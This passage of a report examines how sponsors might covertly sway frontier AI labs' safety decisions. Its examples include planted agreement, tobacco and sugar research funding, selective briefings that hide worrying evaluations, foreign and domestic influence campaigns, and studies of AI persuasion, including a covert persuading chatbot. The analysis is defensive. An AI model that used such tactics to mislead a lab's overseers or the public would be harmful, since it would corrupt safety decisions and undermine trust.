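Workplaces add pressures that the simple model leaves out. People may go along with a manager's view to protect their careers, even if they privately disagree. Neill distinguishes such reputational cascades from informational ones. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that conformity based on sanctions can grow stronger as more people join in, so a new test result may not end it. A sponsor could exploit the silence of employees who keep their doubts private, using very few false supporters.

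### The settings most exposed to false agreement

In a large chat channel, people see thumbs-up reactions appear one at a time, without reasons. This is fairly close to the cascade model, especially if many people in the channel have never met. But every reaction comes from a named account, and anyone can reply with evidence. Planted agreement would probably work best on small questions that nobody thinks are worth checking, such as whether to drop a test that rarely finds anything.

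Petitions are a closer match because people sign publicly, can do so without explaining why, and can be persuaded by early signatures from respected people. After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. Nothing suggests that anyone planted signatures, and many signers had strong reasons of their own. But the threat became safer to make as more people joined, so the final total is weak evidence of how many had independently reached the same view. If a petition hides its signers' names, readers must also trust the organisers to check that the signers are real employees.

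Some anonymous surveys are much easier to manipulate than others. If each employee can answer only once and nobody sees the results until the survey closes, the answers should be close to independent, and a sponsor would gain only as many false answers as it had people inside. If the survey uses an open link and doesn't limit how often someone can answer, one person could submit many answers. Of the settings in a lab, this kind of survey lets a sponsor invent the most agreement with the fewest people. If 100 honest answers split evenly, 20 false ones would give one side a 58% majority. Nobody could ask the supposed respondents for their reasons, and executives might take the result as the view of the staff.

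The closest match to the XZ case is partly outside the labs. Some tools for testing AI models are open-source projects that accept contributions from strangers and may depend on a few busy maintainers. An attacker who gained control of such a tool might change how several labs measure the same ability. There is no known case of this, and a lab that kept its old version and compared the results would have a good chance of noticing the change.

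## Industry money and the direction of research

A sponsor can shift what experts believe without forging complaints or inventing supporters, either by choosing which honest scientists to fund or by choosing which real results to pass on. Tobacco companies did both for decades, and historians still disagree about how far the sugar industry did the same.

Frontier labs are exposed to this because their staff use a lot of outside research on how to test models, which dangers are plausible and which safeguards work. Anyone who shifted that research could affect safety decisions without approaching any employee.

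### Tobacco companies buy uncertainty

On December 14, 1953, the heads of almost every major American cigarette maker met at the Plaza Hotel in New York, according to *Conspiring to Fight Science*. Researchers had recently shown that mice painted with cigarette tar developed tumours, and the popular press had reported the finding. The companies hired the public relations firm Hill and Knowlton and decided to respond with their own research.

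In 1954, more than 400 newspapers carried *A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers*, a full-page advertisement in which the Tobacco Industry Research Committee (TIRC) announced its formation. It said there was no proof that cigarettes caused lung cancer and that research pointed to many possible causes. It promised that a scientist "of unimpeachable integrity" would direct the committee's research, with advice from scientists "disinterested in the cigarette industry". The sponsors printed their names at the bottom, so readers could see who was paying.

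The companies' own chemists were less doubtful. In 1953 Claude Teague of RJ Reynolds reviewed the scientific literature and concluded that clinical studies tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. In a 1962 internal report his colleague Alan Rodgman called the evidence against smoking "overwhelming" and the evidence on the other side "scant".

TIRC's scientific director, the geneticist Clarence Cook Little, testified in 1960 that the committee had conducted no studies of tobacco smoke because nobody had proved that smoke caused cancer. In a 1989 survey, only one in six of the scientists the committee funded said their research had anything to do with smoking and health. Most of them believed that smoking caused serious disease, but the companies could point to a large and respectable research programme as a sign that the question was still open.

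Some of the research was excellent. TIRC supported Wilhelm Hueper of the National Cancer Institute, who showed convincingly that asbestos causes lung cancer. The companies could use his results to suggest that something other than cigarettes was to blame. The committee also promoted work it had not paid for. In 1954 it sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers a pamphlet that stressed favourable studies and questioned the rest.

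Internal documents strongly indicate that the tobacco industry funded research to cast doubt on the link between smoking and disease. A 1969 proposal from the files of the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson includes the line "Doubt is our product". In 1970 Philip Morris's director of research wrote, "We are interested in evidence which we believe denies the allegation" that smoking causes disease. *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995) uses leaked company papers to examine how lawyers helped choose which outside projects the industry funded.

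A 1998 legal settlement dissolved the committee, by then called the Council for Tobacco Research, along with two other industry research bodies. In 2006 a court barred American tobacco companies from recreating them, according to *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community*. The court's *Final Judgment and Remedial Order* held the companies liable under racketeering law.

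The documents are much better evidence of what the companies intended than of what their research programme achieved. In January 1954, 41% of Americans told Gallup that smoking was a cause of lung cancer, and by 1999 the figure was 92%. The change might have come sooner without the industry's efforts. But many doctors and legislators smoked, and the companies gave money to politicians, so policy might have moved slowly even without the research programme.

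### The sugar industry's review

In 1967 the *New England Journal of Medicine* published a two-part review of diet and heart disease by three Harvard nutrition researchers, Robert McGandy, Mark Hegsted and Fredrick Stare. They concluded that people could prevent heart disease by eating less cholesterol and replacing saturated fat with polyunsaturated fat, and they did not think sugar mattered much.

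The Sugar Research Foundation, a trade group, had paid $6,500 (about $49,000 in 2016 money) for the review. It set the review's objective, supplied articles to include and saw drafts before publication. Cristin Kearns, Laura Schmidt and Stanton Glantz found the correspondence in archives and described it in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2016.

The published review did not mention this money. Kearns and her co-authors also argued that the reviewers rejected studies linking sugar to heart disease for weaknesses they tolerated in studies of fat. The reviewers concentrated on cholesterol and gave little weight to triglycerides, blood fats that sugar can raise.

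*Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* (Kearns, Glantz and Schmidt, 2015) reports that in 1954 the Tobacco Industry Research Committee hired the man who had been the Sugar Research Foundation's first scientific director.

The historians David Merritt Johns and Gerald Oppenheimer think people have made far too much of the Harvard review. They published their case in *Science*, and CUNY SPH's *Researchers challenge claims that sugar industry shifted blame to fat* (2018) summarises it. Hegsted's group had just finished a study, paid for by the dairy industry, in which saturated fat raised cholesterol and sugar had little effect. The result dismayed the dairy industry. The sugar industry later heard about the findings and paid the same scientists to review the literature and develop their theories. The American Heart Association already favoured a low-fat diet, food companies funded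 scientists on both sides, and journals did not yet require authors to disclose their funding.

Kearns, Schmidt and Apollonio (2018), in *The sugar industry's influence on policy*, answered that Hegsted's earlier results had no bearing on whether his review was biased. They denied concluding that the review meaningfully changed dietary policy. They also pointed out that later, in the 1970s, the foundation stopped funding a project and did not disclose preliminary data that strengthened the case against sugar. Johns and Oppenheimer replied that members of the group had made stronger claims in interviews, including that the review helped to "derail the discussion about sugar for decades".

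The historians seem to have the stronger argument about the review's effect. Nobody has shown that the Harvard group would have written something different without the money, and $6,500 was a small sum in a field where the dairy industry was also paying for research. The abandoned project looks worse for the foundation, because abandoning it kept evidence from other scientists.

But the historians' defence doesn't entirely clear the sugar industry. If Hegsted already believed what the foundation wanted people to hear, the foundation could help him publish more without needing to change his mind.

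### Paying scientists who already agree

*Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) argues that this kind of funding can mislead a whole field without corrupting anyone in it. Its main example is a group of heart drugs.

An irregular heartbeat, or arrhythmia, came before most heart attacks, so in the 1970s many cardiologists hoped that drugs that suppressed arrhythmias would also prevent heart attacks. The Harvard cardiologist Bernard Lown proposed the idea but warned that the drugs could make arrhythmias worse. His colleagues tested the drugs by counting deaths, which took years. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle were more enthusiastic and measured whether the drugs suppressed arrhythmias, which took days or weeks and cost far less.

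Drug companies funded Morganroth and Winkle. When Winkle found signs of deadly side effects and began testing the drugs more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. Morganroth's views hardly changed after he began working with industry. He published a great deal, and the companies arranged for him to chair a conference on how the US Food and Drug Administration should evaluate such drugs. By the 1980s, researchers without industry money were also using Morganroth's measure.

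A large randomised trial finally measured the drugs' effect on deaths, and in 1989 its investigators reported a sharp increase. Doctors had prescribed the drugs so widely that estimates of the number killed start in the tens of thousands. Several researchers with industry funding helped lead the trial, which supports Holman and Bruner's view that these researchers were honest.

Holman and Bruner then built a simulation to check that honest scientists could produce this result. Twenty researchers compare two treatments, one of which works slightly better. Each has a method that makes the treatments look a little better or worse than they are. They share their data and revise their beliefs rationally. Occasionally a researcher leaves, and their replacement copies the method of someone already in the field, most often someone who runs many trials. A company pays for extra trials by anyone whose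 method makes its inferior treatment look good enough.

To simplify, suppose each of the 20 researchers runs 75 trials a year, and four of them use a method that makes the company's drug look better than it is. A newcomer has a 20% chance of learning that method. If the company pays each of the four to run another 100 trials, they run 700 of the field's 1,900 trials, and the chance rises to about 37%. Each newcomer who learns the method can then attract company money too.

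Public money can make this worse. Suppose a government agency rewards productivity by funding 100 more trials for each researcher who already runs over 100. Only the company's four researchers qualify, and the chance that a newcomer learns their method rises to 48%. If the agency spread the same 400 trials evenly over all 20 researchers, the chance would fall to 34%. In Holman and Bruner's own simulations, an agency that rewarded productivity also made the field less accurate. The agency did much better when it ignored industry-funded work in judging who was productive.

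The model depends on researchers starting with different methods. If they all use the same one, the company has nobody to select. The simulated researchers also never ask whether a colleague's method is any good. Real cardiologists eventually did, though only after years of prescribing the drugs.

AI evaluators face the same kind of choice between quick and slow measures. A researcher can count how often a model refuses a fixed list of dangerous requests in an afternoon. It takes much more work to find out whether a determined person could get dangerous help from the model over several weeks, and the answer may be less reassuring. If companies mostly funded people who used the quick measure, it could become the standard even if nobody argued for weaker safety. This is an analogy, and no published study shows that company funding has had this effect on AI evaluation.

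### Passing on only the convenient studies

A sponsor can also leave the research alone and filter what reaches the people who make decisions.

Suppose a product is harmful and 20 sound studies have tested it. Each had an 80% chance of detecting the harm, so about 16 find it and four miss it by chance. If a sponsor shows its audience only those four, all the evidence they see will favour safety, even though every study is genuine.

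It is possible to calculate how misleading this is. Assume that a study of a harmless product finds nothing 95% of the time, and that the audience starts out thinking harm and safety equally likely. A study that finds nothing is then less likely if the product is harmful, by a factor of 0.20 / 0.95. If the audience takes the four studies for the whole record, it will calculate the odds of harm as

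(0.20 / 0.95)⁴ ≈ 0.002

or about 1 in 500. Someone who saw all 20 would be practically certain that the product was harmful.

The deception is easy to undo, though. Each study that detects harm multiplies the odds of harm by 0.80 / 0.05, or 16. If three of the 16 hidden studies also reach the audience, the odds become about 8 to 1 in favour of harm. Knowing the total number of studies would also help. If the product were harmless, about 19 of the 20 would have found nothing, so the audience should be suspicious of a sponsor that can produce only four such studies.

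*How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) studies this kind of filtering with a simulation based on the tobacco industry. Scientists compare an established option that works half the time with a new one that, unknown to them, works slightly more often. They test the option they prefer, share results and revise their beliefs. Policy makers start out sceptical of the new option, run no tests and hear from some of the scientists. A propagandist sees all the results and sends the policy makers only those in which the new option did badly.

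In many of the simulations, the scientists became almost certain of the truth while the policy makers became almost certain of the opposite. The propagandist never falsified anything and had no effect on the scientists.

Small studies make it much easier for a propagandist to find misleading results to share. If the new option works 55% of the time, about 26% of ten-trial studies will show it succeeding in fewer than half the trials. With 20 scientists each running one such study per round, the propagandist would get about five misleading results each round. The share of misleading studies falls to about 13% with 100 trials per study, and to less than 0.1% with 1,000.

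Weatherall and colleagues also simulated another tobacco industry tactic, in which companies ran and funded studies but published only the ones that helped them. A propagandist with a fixed budget always did best by splitting it across the smallest possible studies and hiding the unwelcome ones. But in a large field with many small studies, it was often cheaper and less risky to use what other scientists had already published.

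Policy makers did better when they heard from more scientists. Adding scientists to the field generally didn't help if the policy makers still listened to the same number, because the extra scientists gave the propagandist more material. A long scientific debate could also help the propagandist when the evidence was weak. Even a well-meaning journalist who reported one result from each side in every round slowed the policy makers down, although they still moved towards the truth.

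The simulated policy makers are unusually trusting. They treat the propagandist's selection of studies as a fair sample, and sometimes count the same study twice, once from the scientist and once from the propagandist. When Weatherall and colleagues removed the double counting, the propagandist became less effective but could still mislead the policy makers.

At a frontier lab, researchers are more like the scientists in this model, because they can read the literature and run tests themselves. Executives and board members are more like the policy makers. They may see a two-page briefing on work that took a team several weeks. An agent of influence who wrote the briefing could mention four reassuring evaluations, leave out 16 worrying ones and defend every sentence as true. Someone who just wanted to release the AI model might do the same. A board member could check for such omissions by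 asking how many evaluations the team had run.

### Company money in AI research

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) compares large technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. It argues that such funding helps companies look socially responsible, influence universities' events and decisions, affect which questions scientists study, and find receptive academics whom they can use. The search for receptive academics is close to what Holman and Bruner describe.

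The comparison identifies similar methods, but the purposes may differ. TIRC existed to cast doubt on a danger that some of the companies' own chemists already accepted. Technology companies fund much ordinary computer science because they want the results and want to hire the students.

Companies' share of AI research has become very large. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that about 70% of new AI PhDs in the United States went to work in industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. Stanford University's AI Index found that companies produced nearly 90% of the notable models of 2024.

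These figures measure where people work and who builds models, not whether company money has changed anyone's conclusions. They do suggest that outside researchers depend on the companies for more than grants. An academic who wants to examine an unreleased model, or the inner workings of a closed one, needs its developer's permission. A company could therefore favour methods it likes by choosing who gets access, without paying anybody.

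Money also comes from people who want labs to be more careful. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, has been one of the largest funders of research on AI risk. Its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. If funders select researchers who already agree with them, so do philanthropists worried about catastrophe, and the field may contain more people who share that worry than it otherwise would. This doesn't make the worry wrong, just as TIRC's money didn't make Hueper wrong about asbestos.

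### State investors and Amodei's memo

Investors can influence a lab more directly because it needs their money to train its next models. Several large investors are backed by states. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, joined OpenAI's funding round in October 2024. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund invested in Anthropic in September 2025. In February 2026, Singapore's fund GIC helped lead a $30 billion investment in Anthropic, and MGX also took part.

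In July 2025, Amodei told his staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, in an internal message that WIRED obtained and published. He conceded that this would probably enrich dictators and said he was not thrilled about it. But he estimated that the Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest, and thought it would be very hard to stay at the frontier without some of it.

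He wanted the investment to be purely financial. He still objected to building large data centres for training models in the region, because that would give authoritarian governments power over AI itself. He also recognised that an investor might gain influence without any formal rights. The prospect of money in later rounds could give the Gulf states "some soft power", he wrote, and make their requests harder to resist. He proposed seeing how much Anthropic could raise without agreeing to such requests, and refusing them if they came.

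The message is the clearest public account by a lab's chief executive of how money might put pressure on the lab's decisions. It describes a risk he foresaw but gives no example of an investor asking for a change in a safety decision. His answer depends on Anthropic being able to refuse. Refusing should be easier when many investors want to buy, and harder when the company urgently needs cash that only one or two funds can supply. The planned sale of shares to the public might reduce the problem by giving Anthropic another way to raise money.

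US law deals mainly with formal kinds of influence. A government committee can review foreign investments that give the investor control of an American company. For companies with sensitive technology, it can also review smaller stakes that come with a board seat, access to technical secrets or a say in important decisions. An investor with none of these who may put in another billion dollars next year is harder to regulate.

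### When funding becomes an influence operation

Company grants to universities, philanthropic support for safety research and publicly announced state investments are generally open and lawful. A company may fund scientists it agrees with and quote studies it likes. An influence operation can hide its sponsor or its purpose, and the Tobacco Industry Research Committee (TIRC) mostly hid its purpose. Readers knew that cigarette companies paid for the research, but the companies said its aim was to find out the truth.

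An AI company's grant would meet the narrower definition for operations against a lab only if the company also concealed its role. If it wanted a rival to drop an expensive safety test, for example, it could secretly fund research critical of the test through a foundation and have the researchers present the results to the rival's staff as independent work. That would be an influence operation even if every result were correct. Naming the company as the funder would show the rival's staff where to look for the effects of selection, but it wouldn't remove those effects, which were present in the cardiologists' case even though their funding was no great secret.

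A state investor's stake in a lab is usually public, but the pressure it applies might not be. Suppose a state fund privately tells a chief executive that it will join the next funding round only if the lab stops testing for a certain kind of misuse, and that she must keep this condition confidential. If she tells the board about the demand, the directors can treat it as a hard bargain and turn it down. If she instead tells her colleagues that the tests cost too much, they will argue about the cost without knowing about the fund's demand.

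## Campaigns aimed at the wider debate that staff follow

A sponsor might influence lab staff without contacting the lab or its investors. People at frontier labs read the same posts, news stories and think-tank papers as everyone else who follows AI, and they talk about them at work. If a campaign persuaded this wider audience that China was about to catch up, for example, the belief would also reach some of the people who decide how long to test a model. Executives might hear it again from customers, investors and legislators.

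Campaigns aimed at the wider debate cost little and involve no recruit inside the lab whom investigators could find. But the sponsor can't choose which employees see the message and has almost no way of learning whether it changed a safety decision.

### Two Chinese campaigns that almost nobody noticed

In June 2026 OpenAI described two groups of ChatGPT accounts it had banned. Both wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese and used VPNs to disguise their location, because OpenAI does not allow access to its models from China. The company judged that both groups were probably based in China.

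OpenAI called the first group "Data Center Bandwagon". Its operators used ChatGPT to produce short comments and images that blamed data centres for raising ordinary Americans' electricity bills. They asked for comic strips, based on reporting in a real regional newspaper, about one grid operator's capacity auctions, which set the price of guaranteed future power. Accounts on X, probably fake, posted the results with links to genuine news stories. Much of what readers saw may therefore have been accurate, and the deception was mainly about who was posting it.

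OpenAI thinks the operators were a social media team at a private Chinese technology company that worked for provincial governments. The data centre campaign was only one of their jobs, and they also tried to harass Chinese dissidents abroad.

The second group, "Tech and Tariffs", produced comments and cartoons accusing the United States of trying to dominate world technology. The operators specified that the cartoons could show President Trump but not China's leader, Xi Jinping. One operator called the accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform with comments.

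OpenAI also connected this group to X accounts that, from late 2025, claimed someone had compromised their ChatGPT data and that their lives had suffered as a result. OpenAI says these claims were entirely false. It found no sign that the accounts had used its models to write the posts, so it based the connection on how the accounts behaved. They repeatedly interacted with the group's known accounts, and once, accounts from both sets quoted the same unrelated post within a few hours. This behaviour makes a connection likely, but it is weaker evidence than the prompts. The prompts contained terms typical of China's public security system, though OpenAI could not establish which institution the operators worked for.

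In a precedent from mining, a Chinese network of fake accounts attacked Lynas Rare Earths in 2022 over the company's planned plant in Texas, then attacked two other companies that had announced new production in North America. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute and the security company Mandiant both concluded that the network aimed to damage the reputations of China's competitors.

Outsiders cannot check much of the June report, because only OpenAI can see the prompts. The company also has an interest in the subject, because it needs new data centres, which it described in the report as "a foundation of US technological leadership", and would benefit if people associated complaints about electricity prices with Beijing. By mid-June, Senator Tom Cotton and the chairman of the House energy committee had asked the administration to investigate Chinese links to such complaints, according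 to FDD's *China-Linked Technology Companies Target U.S. AI Companies and Data Centers* (2026).

However, OpenAI called the debate over data centres legitimate, said the operators were exploiting existing concerns, and found no evidence that their efforts had shifted public opinion. OpenAI would probably have claimed more if it had wanted to exaggerate the threat.

### What the Breakout Scale measures

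OpenAI rated the Tech and Tariffs campaign Category One on the Breakout Scale. Ben Nimmo, who later joined OpenAI, devised the scale for the Brookings Institution in 2020 to compare influence operations by how far their messages spread. Roughly, its categories are:

1. The operation uses one platform, and its messages stay within the community where it first posted them.
2. It uses several platforms without spreading further, or spreads to new communities on one.
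3. It spreads to real audiences on several platforms.
4. Mainstream media pick up its messages.
5. Celebrities or other prominent people amplify them.
6. It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence.

The scale is useful because it doesn't require measuring opinions. For the same reason, it reveals little about persuasion and suits mass campaigns better than small ones. If a sponsor used private messages to win over three people who design a lab's tests, the operation would rate Category One, though it might rate Category Six if somebody traced a changed decision back to it.

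*Operation “VAGue Focus”* (OpenAI, 2025) describes Chinese-speaking operators who posed as a news outlet and a consultancy. They wrote to journalists and researchers, and translated an offer of $2,000 an hour for an interview about US economic policy. OpenAI put the operation's public activity at the low end of Category Two, but said it lacked the evidence to assess the private approaches, which would be more worrying for a lab.

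### Invented journalists and think tanks

Later in 2026 OpenAI reported several operations that had put much more work into appearing respectable.

The first was the International Burke Institute, which claimed to be an "expert community" based in Israel. In *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), OpenAI reported that users in Russia had promoted the institute on LinkedIn, Substack and other platforms, and had replied to posts by real Substack writers. The institute's website listed well-known scholars and ranked countries on a "sovereignty index" that favoured Russia. OpenAI checked 36 of the institute's articles and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations* reported that at least three of the listed experts had worked for the council, and that none of them had heard of the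 institute. OpenAI rated the campaign at the lower end of Category Three.

On October 8, OpenAI published *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, about one Russian and one Iranian operation. According to *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026), OpenAI rated the Russian operation Category Five and the Iranian one Category Four, and had never before reported campaigns with such a high impact.

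The Russian operators ran the Social Research Center, a supposed think tank in Latin America, through an invented leader named Mia Clark. They mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region. During protests in Bolivia in May, they also released a fake recording in which a water company employee said the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government had to deny it publicly.

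The Iranian operators invented at least seven journalists and pitched articles about the war between the United States and Iran. OpenAI found nearly 100 of these articles in about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. The articles seldom attracted many comments, so an operation can receive a Category Four rating even if few people pay attention to it.

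The Social Research Center employed real people, which is the most relevant detail for AI labs. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that these employees apparently did not know they were working for Russians and did their research in good faith. Much of what the centre published was their original work.

A careful reader can catch a copied article, but good research by honest people gives no sign of who is secretly behind it. A state or a rival company that secretly set up an institute on AI policy could choose researchers who already agreed with it, as the makers of the heart drugs did. There is no public evidence that anyone has done this, and neither October operation concerned AI policy.

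### Paid influencers in the United States

American groups also run hidden campaigns about AI. Taylor Lorenz, a journalist who covers influencers, learned of one when somebody offered to pay her to join it, and she wrote about it in WIRED in May 2026. Obsolete, a newsletter about the AI industry, summarises what she and others found.

Marketing agencies working for Build American AI, a nonprofit linked to the political fundraising group Leading the Future, offered influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video about the danger of China's progress in AI. Influencers were to mention risks to jobs, data privacy and national security, according to IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*. An employee of the agency running the campaign told the journalist Taylor Lorenz that it aimed to shift the debate subtly.

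OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave Leading the Future $25 million. OpenAI says that he acted in a personal capacity and that the company has not funded Leading the Future or Build American AI. In June, Build American AI's director called OpenAI a funder in a text message to a reporter, and OpenAI again denied it.

Lorenz and Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an industry watchdog, later connected Build American AI to two anonymous X accounts that appeared to be on opposite sides. One, "Doomers are dumb", mocked people who fear AI. The other, "John Doomer", posed as one of them and posted a picture of an assault rifle. If the connection is right, the second account was presumably meant to make worried people look dangerous. An employee with doubts about a release might then be more reluctant to voice them, though nobody has shown that this happened.

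In November, the Midas Project's publication Model Republic described a larger set of campaigns in *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* It followed tracking links on X to a marketing company called Urban Legend and concluded that over 80 influencers had probably received money to promote articles about AI. The most common themes were that Anthropic and OpenAI were "woke" and that the administration was right about chips and China. Only three of the promoted articles favoured caution. Most posts did not disclose payment, although one was labelled an advertisement and named Build American AI. The links are good evidence that Urban Legend was involved, but they seldom show who hired it.

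These campaigns seem to have been aimed at voters and legislators. Their message about China is still relevant to safety decisions, because someone who believes a Chinese lead would be a disaster has a reason to accept less testing. Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*, reported that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, and some of the labs' safety researchers belong to it.

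Obsolete argues that OpenAI's employees are one audience for the company's denials of a connection to Leading the Future. AI researchers are scarce and can threaten to leave, so executives benefit if staff don't feel responsible for what the group does. This is an inference about motives, and OpenAI had plenty of other reasons to deny a connection. But its chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, told WIRED that the company had addressed the subject in internal posts to employees.

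Foreign states can also use a domestic scandal openly. On June 10, the day OpenAI published its findings about China, *From dark money campaigns to official narratives* (2026), in People's Daily, retold the WIRED story as evidence that Americans were exaggerating the Chinese threat. Readers could take into account that the newspaper belongs to China's Communist Party.

### How much such arguments move people

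None of these investigations measured whether anybody changed their mind. The best-known study of an earlier campaign, published by Gregory Eady and colleagues in *Nature Communications* in 2023, linked a survey of Americans during the 2016 election to the respondents' Twitter feeds. It found no meaningful relationship between exposure to Russian influence accounts and changes in attitudes or voting. 1% of users accounted for 70% of exposures, and the most exposed were mainly strong Republicans. People also saw far more posts from American politicians and news media than from the Russian accounts.

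Something similar may be true of the AI debate. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that drew over 100 million views on X in a day, according to Obsolete. By contrast, most of the posts that OpenAI traced to the Tech and Tariffs campaign got little or no response.

A conversation can be much more persuasive than a post. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 6,923 people to chat with either an AI model or a human, without telling them which. In the main experiments, they discussed a British policy question. Debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of major international competitions shifted opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI shifted it by 4.6 points more. AI also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points.

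The advantage seems to come from volume. The AI models wrote 294 words per message, compared with 54 for the debaters, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited the models to human length and speed, the models made about 12 claims and only matched the debaters, who by then had received extra coaching. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants mostly could not tell them apart.

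Five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders. This would discourage a sponsor who wanted to change a lab's culture, but one who cared about a single release would need the effect to last only until the decision was made.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested something closer to a covert campaign. The researchers built a chatbot and let 3,160 people use it for four weeks, so that they came to trust it. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version that argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the topic could come up without arousing suspicion, while others used the ordinary version. At the end, some of those in the second group had one openly persuasive conversation about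 the policy.

Over eight weeks, the covert chatbot moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's views differ. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36, roughly ten times as much. If opinions follow a bell curve, the covert chatbot would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 51st percentile, and the open conversation would move them to about the 64th.

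This is reassuring about chatbots that try to persuade people without their noticing, but less so about influence operations, because a sponsor can hide its identity and still have its case argued openly. The covert chatbot had to wait for a natural opening, whereas a paid expert could raise the subject at once and argue as hard as anyone else, concealing only who was paying. In that respect, the expert would be more like Hackenburg's persuaders, who argued openly with people who didn't know whom or what they were talking to.

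Getting people to listen may be the harder problem. Hackenburg and colleagues paid participants for conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes, and few strangers online can expect that much attention. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, points out that every campaign and intelligence agency can now use highly persuasive AI, and argues there is no evidence of it working outside studies. This lack of evidence makes large hidden effects on the public less likely, but a successful attempt on a few people would be much harder to see.

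### Why the averages may not describe a lab

Nobody has run these experiments on the staff of frontier labs, who know far more about AI than the public does. Their knowledge should protect them against false claims about their own work. OpenAI's engineers, for example, could check the story about compromised ChatGPT data against their own records.

In Hackenburg's experiments, AI's lead over human persuaders was modestly smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew relatively little (7.0 points). But this compares AI with human persuaders, so it doesn't show how well knowledge protects people from either. Lab staff also hold important beliefs that they can't check, including how far Chinese labs have got and whether a competitor is about to release a model. Campaigns about such questions seem more likely to influence them than false stories about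 their own company.

Coworkers may help by correcting false claims that staff have come to believe. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had AI models argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans. The models could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, but a later correction reversed the increase. Somebody will probably correct an employee who repeats a false claim at lunch, but not one who keeps it to herself.

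A sponsor might also aim only to create doubt. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports experiments in which conversations with AI made people less confident in their views for up to 21 days, but did not strengthen anyone's views. A staff member who had meant to object to a release might stay silent if she became a little less sure, even if she never came to favour it.

Small average effects can matter when a decision is close. Suppose nine people are deciding whether to keep an expensive test. Five want to keep it, and the other four will not change their minds. If ordinary events give each of the five a 10% chance of switching before the vote, the chance that at least one does, and the test goes, is

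1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

Now suppose a campaign separately gives each of them a 2% chance of switching. The chance of losing the test rises to

1 − (0.9 × 0.98)⁵ ≈ 47%

The campaign matters, but if the group drops the test, there is only about a one in eight chance that the campaign changed the outcome. Neither the lab nor the sponsor could tell from the vote whether it had.

A message written for one particular researcher may not work much better than a general one. Argyle and colleagues (2025) had AI tailor political messages to individuals and found that a single generic message did nearly as well. An operator who had spent months reading one researcher's papers might do better than their system, but nobody seems to have tested this.

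The bigger gap in the evidence is about personal relationships. Hackenburg's persuaders were strangers to the people they talked to, and the researchers note that messages between people who know each other can be unusually effective. They also leave open whether repeated conversations would make the effect last or grow. Velez and colleagues tested eight weeks of repeated contact and found almost no effect. But their chatbot had to avoid the subject most of the time, whereas a friend in the same field could bring up a lab's next release every week without seeming odd.

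## What lab security frameworks protect and what they leave out

A social media campaign can reach a lab's staff without the security department being able to stop it. A recruiter trying to befriend an engineer, or an applicant who already works for someone else, faces vetting, locked doors and wary colleagues. Labs built most of these protections to prevent theft, but some would also hinder a sponsor trying to change a safety decision.

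### RAND's five security levels

Much of the discussion about AI security uses a five-level scale from *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur et al., 2024), a report published by RAND, an American research organisation. The levels describe the protection a lab would need to stop increasingly powerful attackers from stealing its model weights.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended the scale to research secrets, the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. These are harder to protect than model weights. A lab can keep weights on a few guarded servers, and RAND's level 2 already rules out copies on laptops. But researchers carry ideas in their heads and can give away a valuable one in a short conversation at a party.

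The table shows the attackers at each level and some of the personnel measures that RAND lists for research secrets. Each level also includes the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Their rough resources | Personnel measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Confidentiality agreements |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | Security training, exit procedures, protection for whistleblowers |
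| 3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million; insiders have less money but more access | Screening of new hires, software that flags unusual behaviour, random spot checks |
| 4 | Leading intelligence services on ordinary operations | 100 people, one year, $10 million | Surveillance of staff, reporting of relationships, travel limits, compulsory holidays |
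| 5 | The most capable states on their top priorities | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | Government clearances or an equivalent, no remote work, possibly housing on site |

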